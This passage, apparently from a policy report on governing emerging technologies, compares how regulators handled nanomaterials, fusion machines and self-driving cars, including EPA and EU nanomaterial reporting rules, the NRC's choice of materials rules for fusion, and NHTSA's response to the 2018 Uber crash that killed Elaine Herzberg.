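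In July 2004, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they saw no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and that nobody from industry had raised the subject. They thought many nanotechnologies posed no new risk to health. Almost all the concern was about particles and nanotubes that were loose, in workshop air or in a cosmetic, rather than fixed inside a solid product. But few studies had examined what happened when people inhaled manufactured particles, and there was almost no information about their effects on other species.

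Before that evidence was available, the academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat loose nanoparticles as hazardous waste, and that the government forbid their use for cleaning up polluted groundwater until more was known. They also proposed a research centre on the particles' effects, costing £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. The government broadly welcomed the report but never set up the centre.

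Attitudes in Washington also changed. In 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee, had dismissed the Greenpeace report as the work of people "on the extreme". Two years later he asked for more funding for research into the risks, because government, industry and environmentalists now agreed it was needed.

### Did grey goo get in the way?

Swiss Re complained in 2004 that debate had focused on intelligent, self-reproducing particles, while the hazards of materials already on the market "have attracted little attention". Ball similarly worried that grey goo might be the only thing people ever learned about nanotechnology.

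However, fear of the robots put nanotechnology in the news, and the coverage helped produce the Royal Society report. The report's discussion of safety was mostly about particles. Rip and van Amerom suspect that the ETC Group and Prince Charles had used grey goo to get people to listen. Both dropped it in July 2004. The ETC Group denied ever having spoken of it, although it had. The prince wrote that he had never used the expression, according to Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004). By then neither needed it to get attention. The ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) observed that people in Europe and North America were openly discussing the risks of nanoscale materials, in sharp contrast to the year before.

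The public may never have been very frightened. In a survey for the Royal Society report, only 29 per cent of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could say what it was. Of those who could, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent expected it to make life worse. When the ETC Group searched the internet in 2004, it found that most mentions of the grey goo threat came from scientists and promoters who worried that the public believed in it.

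The robot story probably helped the study of particles more than it hurt it, at least in Britain. It may have drawn some attention away from the particles in 2002 and 2003, but the Royal Society report came only two years after the ETC Group's first demand. The story also can't explain the later delay in oversight. Almost everyone had stopped talking about grey goo by the end of 2004, yet the United States had no general reporting duty for nanoscale materials already on the market until 2017. This history is relevant to the debate over whether warnings of human extinction distract from AI's present harms.

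The argument also hurt Drexler. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, and that military misuse was a more immediate threat. Journalists reported this as a confession that grey goo had been a fantasy. In 2007 a British research council granted £2.5 million to scientists trying to invent a machine that builds materials molecule by molecule, using a different method from Drexler's. Such machines were still a long way off, but the ridicule had made it harder to discuss what to do if they were ever built.

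### Revolutionary and familiar

Promoters of nanotechnology had reason to describe it differently depending on what they wanted. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, found two pairs of conflicting claims in their writing. They called nanotechnology revolutionary to raise hopes. When the public became afraid, promoters called it familiar, since car tyres had contained nanoscale carbon for decades and Roman glassmakers had used tiny particles of gold and silver in the fourth century. They also argued against regulation by saying the technology was coming whatever anyone did, but when they wanted research money or friendlier laws, they said its future was precarious.

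Sparrow doesn't accuse all of nanotechnology's supporters of dishonesty. Most of the speeches and reports used only one claim from each seemingly contradictory pair, and a careful writer might be able to reconcile the two. The word "nanotechnology" covers so many products that some could be revolutionary and others familiar. Opponents also changed their emphasis to suit the occasion.

The pattern is still bad for oversight, because funders and regulators may hear opposite descriptions of the same material. If a regulator believes a particle is familiar, old tests seem good enough. The comparison with tyres and soot does not justify that belief. Sparrow points out that accidental particles come in many sizes and shapes, while manufacturers make theirs uniform, so the two may well behave differently in the body. Some accidental particles, such as those in diesel exhaust, are also known to kill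 people.

American law made the problem worse. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company has to notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical. The EPA decided in 2008 that a nanoscale form of a chemical already on the market was not new if its molecules were the same. A company could therefore advertise a material's novel properties while the law treated the material as an old one. If a particle can do something that larger grains cannot, the company should have to show that the new property is safe. Sparrow analysed what promoters wrote but did not test whether regulators believed it, so we can't say how much promoters' arguments influenced the EPA's decision.

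Companies also discovered that the "nano" label could hurt them. In spring 2006 a German bathroom spray called Magic Nano had to come off the market after about 100 people reported breathing problems. Investigators blamed the aerosol, and the product may not have contained any nanomaterial. Around this time some firms that had advertised their products as "nano" removed the word from the packaging. This protected their sales but left consumers and regulators with less information about which products contained nanoparticles.

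### How much safety research was enough?

In March 2010 the website AOL News published a series accusing the American government of spending billions on nanotechnology and comparatively little on its dangers. The office that coordinates the national nanotechnology initiative replied that spending on environmental, health and safety research had tripled, from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010 (Bosso, 2016, *Settling into the midstream*). It had actually grown to about 2.6 times the 2005 level. The government spent $1.7 billion on nanotechnology research in total in 2010, so safety received a little over 5 per cent.

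It's hard to say what the right percentage would have been, because much of the $1.7 billion paid for work on things like computer chips, which do not release particles that people could inhale. A better test is whether the safety research gave regulators the information they needed. It had not done so by December 2011, when the EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked the information and procedures to manage the risks of nanomaterials effectively.

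The coordinating office had also argued that people should weigh an "essentially theoretical risk" against better products, economic growth and jobs. But much of the growth was theoretical too. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010), a report by the auditors who check federal agencies for Congress, repeated a forecast that the world market for products containing nanomaterials would reach $2.6 trillion by 2015. Such a forecast can count the full price of each product, so a $500 phone adds $500 to the total even if it contains only one dollar's worth of nanomaterial. Swiss Re, despite its caution, had passed on a similar forecast of more than a trillion by 2015. A regulator who weighed such a number against an unmeasured risk would nearly always allow the product.

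### The EPA asks nicely

The EPA first tried to fill the gaps in its knowledge with a voluntary reporting scheme. In January 2008 it invited companies to send in what they knew about the nanoscale materials they made. Britain had started a similar scheme in 2006.

After nearly a year, the EPA's voluntary reporting programme had collected information on fewer than a tenth of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the agency thought companies were probably producing. It had data on toxicity or on what happened to the material in the environment for at most a few per cent. Only four companies had agreed even to consider testing. These figures come from the EPA's interim report, as summarised in the Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). The fund is a campaign group that had wanted compulsory reporting from the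 start, but the EPA itself concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

Companies had little reason to report safety data voluntarily. A test costs money, and a bad result could bring lawsuits, while a competitor that kept quiet would avoid both. The EPA couldn't tell whether the firms that took part had reported everything or only their safest materials. A legal duty to report would not have guaranteed good data, as the late reports from gene therapy trials had shown, but it would have let the agency punish companies that broke it.

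In November 2010 the EPA sent the White House a proposed rule that would have required companies to notify the agency before putting an existing chemical to a significant new use in nanoscale form, giving it a chance to object. Officials in the White House budget office and other agencies sent comments, which the EPA answered in 2011, but they were still reviewing the proposal in June 2014. By 2016 the EPA had merged the draft into a narrower rule about reporting, and it never issued the broader rule, according to GAO.

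The narrower rule came out in January 2017 and took effect that August. It requires manufacturers and importers to tell the EPA once what each nanoscale form of an existing chemical is, how much of it they make, how workers and others might be exposed to it, and what health and safety data they already have. It does not require new tests. Denison and McCormick, in *At last*, welcomed the rule on behalf of the Environmental Defense Fund but listed several gaps. It leaves out clumps of particles larger than 100 nanometres, though these may break up later, and nanoscale films on surfaces, which may wear away. They blamed both industry and other parts of the government for the rule's delay of more than ten years.

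The United States did regulate some nanoparticles. The EPA has reviewed more than 160 notices for new nanoscale chemicals since 2005, including carbon nanotubes, according to its *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. The agency limited how companies could use some of them, required protective equipment and ordered tests. The main gap was for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals such as silver and titanium dioxide, which people were more likely to find in shops.

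### Europe counts the particles

The European Union started by defining nanomaterials. The European Commission recommended a definition in 2011 and revised it in 2022. Roughly, a material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Counting particles matters because a definition based on weight could miss the small ones. One particle 1,000 nanometres wide weighs as much as a million particles 10 nanometres wide.

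EU requirements vary by product. Cosmetics companies have had to put the word "nano" beside nanoscale ingredients on labels since 2013, and food companies since the end of 2014. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, dates from 2006 and makes companies responsible for providing safety data, but at first it did not explain clearly what data they had to provide for nanoscale forms. Since January 2020, amendments have required companies that register a chemical to describe its nanoscale forms and supply safety information about them. Registration is required only from one tonne a year, so smaller quantities can go unregistered. France has had a compulsory national register since 2013 that covers much smaller amounts.

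European companies therefore have to give more information than American ones, and give it more often. However, a label does not show that an ingredient is safe, and Europe was also slow to act. The 2020 amendments came more than 15 years after the Royal Society report.

### Old laws, or a lack of agreement?

Bosso, a political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, explains the American delay mostly by old laws rather than by hype. He reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology from 2003 to 2013. In his view, nanomaterials arrived in a regulatory system that Congress had built for ordinary chemicals between 1969 and 1976 and had hardly repaired since. The 1976 chemicals law let about 62,000 existing substances stay on the market without systematic testing, and it allowed companies to keep much of their data secret. In 1991, in a case about asbestos, a court made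 it so difficult to ban a substance under this law that the EPA stopped trying. If nanotubes had turned out to be as harmful as asbestos, as Swiss Re feared, the EPA would have had to act under the same law.

The comparison with Europe supports Bosso's argument. Europeans heard the same promises and the same stories about grey goo, but the EU had passed a new chemicals law in 2006, which regulators could build on. An attempt in Congress to modernise the American chemicals law collapsed after the 2010 election.

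But old laws cannot be the whole explanation. The EPA based its 2017 reporting rule on a power from the 1976 Act, so it could have required the same information in 2008 instead of asking companies to volunteer it. Its inspector general also thought that existing laws gave it enough authority. The White House could have let the 2010 proposal go forward for public comment, but did not. The more important obstacle seems to have been the second one Bosso identifies, that companies, campaigners and politicians could not agree on stricter rules and no crisis forced them to. Even this obstacle was not permanent. In 2016 Congress reformed the chemicals law with surprising ease because large chemical firms and environmental groups both wanted reform by then.

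Expectations had more effect on research. Federal money for nanotechnology paid for safety studies and for social scientists who worked on anticipatory governance, which means preparing for several possible futures. Bosso doubts that a network of independent experts on the subject would have existed without this funding. The high hopes for nanotechnology therefore led to more knowledge about its risks, but not to a regulator willing or able to demand the missing data.

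Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley gave a more favourable verdict in Nature Nanotechnology in 2023. They credit scientists, companies, governments and others with working together early on the risks, and recommend that AI developers learn from this. Maynard had advised on nanotechnology's safety for many years, so he was partly judging his own field's work. Their verdict has some support, since the public backlash that promoters feared, like the one against genetically modified food, never came. But people are unlikely to protest against particles they haven't heard of, and the lack of protest doesn't show that the particles are safe.

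The evidence on safety is mixed. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly causing cancer in humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others. The comparison with asbestos was therefore reasonable for some nanotubes, but not for nanomaterials in general. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because its food safety agency could no longer rule out that the particles, some of which are nanoscale, damage DNA.

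Bosso predicted in 2016 that people would soon stop talking about "nano" as a separate subject and go back to talking about pesticides, drugs and materials. This has largely happened. In 2026 nano-safety is mostly a branch of ordinary chemicals regulation. The EU handles it through REACH and its rules for particular products, and Surber (2025), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, still finds tensions there between safety and innovation. In the United States, most federal funding for studying nanotechnology's social effects had ended by 2016. When the EPA updated its account of the subject in August 2025, it was still reviewing new chemicals and collecting the one-time reports. The one-time reporting rule does not require a company that reported a material in 2018 to tell the EPA how much of that material it makes today.

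## Fusion: writing the rules before the machine works

Regulators were still asking for basic data about nanomaterials years after the first products went on sale. They began much earlier with fusion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed rules for fusion machines in February 2026, when no company had yet sold electricity from one. To judge how dangerous the machines would be, it had to rely on small experiments, older studies and what companies told it about unfinished designs.

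### What could go wrong

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei join to produce helium and a fast neutron, which carries about four-fifths of the energy. But nuclei repel each other, so operators have to heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it becomes a plasma, a gas in which electrons have separated from their nuclei. The machine has to hold the plasma in place, often with powerful magnets.

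In a fission reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and operators have to stop this chain reaction from growing out of control. Fusion has no such chain reaction. If the magnets fail or the plasma cools, fusion stops by itself. The chamber also holds very little fuel at any moment, perhaps a tenth of a gram.

The main danger is that radioactive material could escape. Tritium is radioactive, and because it is a form of hydrogen it can seep through hot metal and get into drinking water. It is scarce in nature, so a power plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, some of which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. The neutrons also make the machine's structure radioactive, and the plasma wears away the inner wall, leaving radioactive dust.

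The NRC's proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), includes estimates of how much tritium fusion sites would hold. ITER, an international experiment under construction in France, is expected to hold up to 4,000 grams, with a radioactivity of about 40 million curies. Companies planning plants in the United States have told the NRC to expect about 5 to 10 million curies, or 500 to 1,000 grams.

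Experts disagree about the heat that radioactive parts keep producing after a machine shuts down. At Three Mile Island, this heat melted half the core after the chain reaction had stopped. The NRC does not expect fusion machines to need emergency cooling systems to remove it. But its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, calculated in *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022) that parts facing the plasma in a power plant could produce up to one megawatt per cubic metre, about as much as the core of an ordinary reactor. Parts deeper in the structure would produce perhaps a hundredth of that.

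### Three ways to regulate fusion

In 2009 the NRC declared that it had authority over commercial fusion but told its staff to wait until deployment was more predictable before spending much effort on rules. Waiting was a reasonable way to avoid writing rules for the wrong machine, but it made the start of that work depend on forecasts of when fusion would be deployed.

In 2019 Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027. The commissioners asked their staff for options on fusion in 2020, and the staff presented three in January 2023. The first was to treat fusion plants like fission reactors. The second was to use the NRC's rules for radioactive materials, which already cover portable gauges, particle accelerators and the large irradiators that sterilise medical equipment. The third was a hybrid, in which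 the NRC would start with the materials rules and later write criteria for deciding which fusion machines needed reactor rules.

The advisory committee wanted the hybrid. It thought the materials rules suited a machine with little tritium in active use, for example less than 10 grams, and little radioactivity in its structure, but that a full-sized plant would be different. By the committee's figures, a plant producing a gigawatt of heat would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, or roughly 150 grams a day, and would need about a kilogram moving through its systems. The committee cited decades of studies that had found risks to public health at that scale, including a 1989 study led by John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser. It told the staff it was incorrect to state categorically that a fusion plant's hazards would be much lower than those of a large fission reactor.

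The staff answered that the older studies had assumed bigger machines. In the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2022), they expected a commercial plant to hold less than 100 grams of tritium. Based on information from developers, they also expected an accident to expose the public to less radiation than the level that calls for an emergency plan. Even so, the staff also recommended the hybrid, according to *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), a history by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that works on fusion policy.

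Four members of Congress's Fusion Caucus (2023) wanted the materials rules. In February 2023, they wrote to the NRC's chairman that the hybrid could confuse companies and delay their work. They added that the industry aimed to have pilot plants by the early 2030s and that uncertainty could drive it to other countries. The commissioner who spoke of a "nuclear power race" in 1953 had made much the same argument.

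In April 2023 the commissioners chose the materials rules, against the advice of their staff and the committee. Crowell explained the choice in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001*. He accepted that the first machines were unlikely to be dangerous enough to need reactor rules, and thought the materials rules could become stricter as plants grew. He also worried that writing criteria for the hybrid would create uncertainty that could "unreasonably inhibit" the development and commercial use of fusion. His comments don't reveal whether the hazard or the industry's prospects mattered more.

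Congress made the choice harder to reverse in 2024 by writing it into law. The ADVANCE Act classed fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator and put the radioactive material they produce under the materials rules. The commissioners received a draft of the detailed rule that December and published it 14 months later.

Britain had already made the same choice. In 2022, its government decided that regulating fusion plants as nuclear reactors would be "disproportionate and unnecessary". An official of the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive substances in England, told a 2026 conference that Britain treats fusion like any other non-nuclear use of radioactive material, according to Nuclear Newswire's *RIC panel discusses pathway to fusion commercialization* (2026). Britain did not adopt a hybrid because it had concluded that even the worst hazard from any proposed design would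 be significantly less than a fission plant's.

Britain and the United States did not reach the same answer fully independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The members of Congress used Britain's decision to argue that the United States would lose companies if it were stricter. The report behind the British conclusion came from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which runs the country's fusion research and has a strong interest in seeing fusion succeed, though that doesn't make its estimate wrong.

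### "Near-term" without a date

The NRC meant its decision to cover "near-term" fusion machines. It explains in the 2026 proposal that this phrase, which the staff described in their 2023 options paper, does not refer to a particular period. A machine is near-term if it has certain physical characteristics:

- It contains no material that could sustain a fission chain reaction.
- It stops producing energy and radioactive material without anyone intervening if something goes wrong.
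- It needs no active cooling after shutdown to keep its radioactive material confined.
- A credible accident would give people only a low dose, for example less than 1 rem to someone outside the site. A CT scan of the abdomen gives roughly that much.
- Fusion continues only while engineered systems heat, fuel or confine the plasma.

This is a good way to write a rule when nobody can trust the schedule, because a machine with these characteristics falls under the same rules whether it starts operating in 2028 or 2048. The NRC doesn't have to decide which forecast to believe.

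The definition is weaker for designs that seem more dangerous than near-term machines. The NRC's staff are supposed to consult the states about such designs, tell the commissioners and recommend what to do. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, Wright wanted the staff to return to the Commission whenever a design lacked any of six characteristics. The Commission's secretary, Brooke Clark, recorded a looser instruction in *Staff Requirements* (2023). The staff should act if a design's hazards are "sufficiently beyond" those of near-term machines, and they decide how much is sufficient.

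The 1 rem figure also doesn't decide which rules apply. Under the existing materials rules, an applicant who wants to hold more than 20,000 curies of loose tritium, about 2 grams, has to show that an accident would give nobody outside the site more than 1 rem or, failing that, write an emergency plan for the surrounding area. CATF points out that a plant that needs such a plan can still get a licence under the materials rules. The dose is therefore a trigger, a measurable condition fixed in advance, for an emergency plan but not for reactor rules. The advisory committee's 10 grams could have been a trigger for reactor rules, but the commissioners had turned down the option that would have required such a number.

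The expected amount of tritium has also grown. In 2022 the staff rejected the committee's figure of a kilogram partly because they expected less than 100 grams per plant. The companies' figure in the 2026 proposal is at least five times as large, with an upper end of about a kilogram. The two figures may cover different designs, and elsewhere in the proposal the NRC expects only that a plant's tritium "could exceed 100 grams". But the larger figure matters for safety. The committee estimated that a plant could release about 50 grams in the worst case before people nearby might have to evacuate. That is half the tritium in a plant with 100 grams, but only 5 per cent of the tritium in a plant with 1,000 grams.

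The NRC left some other questions for later because it lacked information. Its tables for classifying radioactive waste date from the early 1980s and omit some substances that fusion could produce. The NRC can't add them yet because it doesn't know which will matter most until companies choose all the metals for their machines. For now, it proposes that unfamiliar fusion waste go only to disposal sites that have calculated the radiation dose to someone who accidentally digs into it.

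Tritium is also hard to count because it soaks into components, where it can't easily be measured. But it is useful in nuclear weapons, and its owners must report losses as small as 10 millicuries, about a millionth of a gram, if the tritium is still missing after 30 days. One state has exempted a company from this rule because it couldn't keep track of such small amounts, and the NRC has asked the public whether it should raise the threshold for everyone.

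Crowell had also raised the concern that someone might use a fusion machine's neutrons to make plutonium or similar material for weapons. The 2026 list omits the last of Wright's six characteristics, that a machine could not readily be adapted for this. The NRC now relies on export controls and on international inspections, which would apply once an operator started putting nuclear material into the machine.

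### The states go first

The NRC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. In March, it told Congress that it would finish the rule by December 2027 (NRC, 2026). It is also rewriting its other regulations under Executive Order 14300, so it may change the materials rules again soon afterwards.

Companies don't have to wait, because regulating fusion under the materials rules also lets states license the plants. Only the NRC can license a fission reactor, but 40 states have agreements that let them regulate radioactive materials themselves. These states will license most commercial fusion plants, according to Power Magazine. Some had been regulating fusion experiments for more than 25 years, and by March 2026 states had used the NRC's draft guidance to license fusion machines.

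Washington State, where Helion is based, was the first state to face a planned commercial plant. Helion has promised to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. In its *Vision and Strategy* (2026), the NRC expected the state's review of the application for Helion's first power plant to finish in 2026 or 2027. In June, Tennessee became the first state with its own set of fusion regulations (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026). Less than three months later, it gave Type One Energy a licence for Bull Run, the site of a former coal plant. Nuclear Newswire's headline, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run* (2026), calls the licence commercial, but in January the NRC described the machine under review in Tennessee as a prototype.

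State officials know the materials rules well but know less about large fusion plants. When Congress created the agreements in 1959, it kept the most complex technologies under federal control because it doubted that any state could handle them. Crowell wanted states to be able to hand fusion back to the NRC if it became too much for them. The NRC is also still learning. It launched an introductory course for its own and state staff in December 2025, and it plans to develop an inspection programme in 2027. In 2028, the year Helion's plant is supposed to start, it plans to finish assessing which skills its reviewers and inspectors lack.

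The reviews are also narrower than those for fission reactors. A fission company must submit a full description of its plant, and regulators check the design themselves. A fusion company needs to describe only what relates to its radioactive material, and officials mainly look at its procedures, training and controls. They can add conditions to a licence if they see a problem, but they may miss one if they don't check the design independently, especially in a type of machine that nobody has run before.

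Experience with small fusion machines may not help much in judging the safety of power plants. An earlier experiment at Princeton could hold at most 5 grams of tritium on its site, while the plants that companies now describe would hold 100 to 200 times as much. Experts recognised a new danger in fission reactors only after manufacturers had begun scaling them up in the 1960s. Fusion can't produce a runaway chain reaction, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to treat 25 years of safe experiments as proof that the power plants will be safe.

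### Did fusion arrive on time?

Fusion's supporters have tended to predict it too early. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion within two decades. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000, but nobody built one. Pesch observed that promoters often blame a failure on too little money, and in this case Congress did provide much less than the plan required.

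Large projects have fallen behind schedule even when governments kept paying for them. When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they hoped to produce the first plasma in 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium together to 2039.

Private companies promised to be faster, but some have also missed dates. Helion announced in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, meaning it would produce more electricity than it used. Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to run its SPARC machine in 2025, then moved the date to 2027. When the NRC published its proposal in February 2026, net power was still a target for the mid-to-late 2020s.

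In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules, and the reaction released 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy equalled only about 1 per cent of the electricity used, and some of it would be lost in converting heat to electricity.

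The NRC repeated the industry's hopes in its March 2026 report, expecting the first commercial machine "as early as 2028". This was hype, because a company would have to sell electricity within about two years using a kind of machine that had never produced more electricity than it used. Past failures don't show that the new dates are wrong, however, because companies now have stronger magnets and much more private money, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems is using AI to speed up its design work. A regulator that assumed fusion would always be late could be caught unprepared.

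### Lower hazard or better lobbying?

The safety argument for the materials rules is fairly strong, at least for the first machines. A fusion machine can't have the kind of runaway reaction that destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl, and many reactor rules would have nothing to apply to. The advisory committee itself thought that reactor rules could over-regulate many fusion facilities. The materials rules already cover a wide range of dangers, and they require more from a company that holds more radioactive material. Applying the NRC's reactor rules to every fusion machine would have made small experiments expensive without making them much safer.

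Some evidence also suggests that the industry's expectations influenced the result. The commissioners went further than their own experts advised, and at least one said he was partly trying to protect commercialisation. Members of Congress had warned them that companies might leave. Developers supplied some of the main figures on the hazard. The NRC's *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status* records that the Fusion Industry Association and Helion wrote to the agency several times while the rule was pending. The association later backed the proposal, which the NRC called "a deregulatory action of high interest for stakeholders". None of this proves that lobbying changed anyone's vote, and state regulators, who had no product to sell, mostly supported the materials rules too.

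The low hazard of small machines is enough to explain why the NRC didn't start with reactor rules, but it can't explain why the commissioners refused to write criteria for large plants, because nobody had shown that those would be equally harmless. Expectations probably explain more of that refusal.

The industry argued against the criteria on the grounds that investors needed certainty. A company designing a plant in 2023 would have had to wait several years to learn which rules applied to it, which was a real drawback. But a published limit on tritium would eventually have given companies more certainty than the phrase "sufficiently beyond". The promised dates don't support the industry's argument either. If large plants were coming by the early 2030s, the NRC needed to decide soon how to treat them, and if they were decades away, it had plenty of time to write the criteria.

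The NRC has since shown that it can tie its plans to measurable progress. It keeps a table of industry milestones, with an action to take when companies reach each one, but the table is for deciding when to ease the licensing of mass-produced machines. If a plant turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the only instruction is to tell the commissioners.

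## Self-driving cars: oversight through a boom, a slump and a recovery

Regulators of self-driving cars had less time than the NRC, which could prepare rules for fusion plants before anyone had built one, because companies tested unfinished cars on public streets, among people who had not agreed to take part. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls, while the states license drivers and decide who may use their roads. A self-driving car is both a vehicle and a driver, so NHTSA and the states could each expect the other to regulate it.

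### Promises with dates

Company leaders often gave dates for their promises, so the promises are easy to check. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals working as a taxi in 2021. Its chief executive admitted in 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving technology. Lyft's president predicted in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, but Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021.

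Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In April 2019 he promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) for the following year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, was closer to success than its rivals. In March 2018 it said it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars over about two years, enough for a million trips a day. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, or just over 70,000 a day.

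The predictions of 2016 were hype, because no company had yet sold a ride in a car without a human ready to take over. However, the predictions were more wrong about when the technology would be ready than about what it could eventually do.

### Guidance without duties

NHTSA published its first policy on self-driving cars in September 2016. The agency planned to ask developers for a safety self-assessment, a report on how they were dealing with the dangers, and said it might later make these reports compulsory. The second version, a year later, listed 12 topics for the reports to cover, such as cybersecurity and how well the car detects objects. But reporting was voluntary, as it had been in the scheme the EPA tried for nanomaterials, and NHTSA did not have to approve the reports it received.

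Congress came close to passing a law on self-driving cars in 2017. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September without a recorded vote, and a Senate committee unanimously approved a similar bill in October. Both bills would have required safety reports, stopped states from regulating the cars' design or performance, and let manufacturers sell far more cars that did not meet ordinary federal standards. The House bill would have raised the limit for each manufacturer in stages from 2,500 cars a year to 100,000. Several Democratic senators thought the safety provisions were too weak, and the Senate bill died at the end of 2018.

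The states competed for the industry. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber took its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads". Ducey's 2015 executive order let companies test there without applying. Its only condition about automated driving was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct the car if necessary.

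### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross its path. It determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The system therefore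 relied on the human operator to intervene, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

Uber had used two operators in each car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras pointed at the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The switch to one operator suggests that Uber was in a hurry, though the investigators did not try to show that competition had caused it.

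The NTSB also examined the voluntary safety reports. By the time it finished its investigation in November 2019, only 16 companies had sent one to NHTSA, while 62 had permits to test in California. The reports varied greatly in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. Uber submitted its report in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a report from every company testing on public roads and judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough.

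NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that the voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. The NTSB accepted that measuring how well a car perceives its surroundings was difficult. But even without a perfect measure, a regulator could see that a company had no plan for keeping its operators off their phones.

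Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change its rules, so at the end of 2019 any other company could still test there as Uber had.

### A compulsory order during the slump

By then investors and companies were losing patience. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to a smaller company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Hopes for self-driving cars were low by the time NHTSA introduced a mandatory requirement.

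In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report their crashes, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covered self-driving cars and driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but require a person to watch the road. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), a company had one day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. It had to report all other crashes of self-driving cars monthly. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if the software had handed control back just before the impact. Fines could reach $22,992 a day for each violation, up to about $115 million.

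NHTSA issued the order under the existing vehicle safety law, which dates from 1966 and lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". It treated driving software as vehicle equipment. It could therefore have issued the order in 2016. The new administration that took office in January 2021 probably helps explain the change of policy.

The slump did little to hinder the order, because the order did not depend on a forecast of whether robotaxis would ever make money. Driver assistance was already common in cars on the road, and test cars were crashing. The order also avoided the problem NHTSA had raised in 2020, because it's much easier for experts to agree on whether an air bag inflated than on what makes a good safety plan.

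NHTSA has since relaxed the order twice. From May 2023, companies had five days to report some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes too, and ended the requirement to report many minor crashes that cause no more than $1,000 of damage. It keeps the remaining reporting requirements in place for three years from April 2025.

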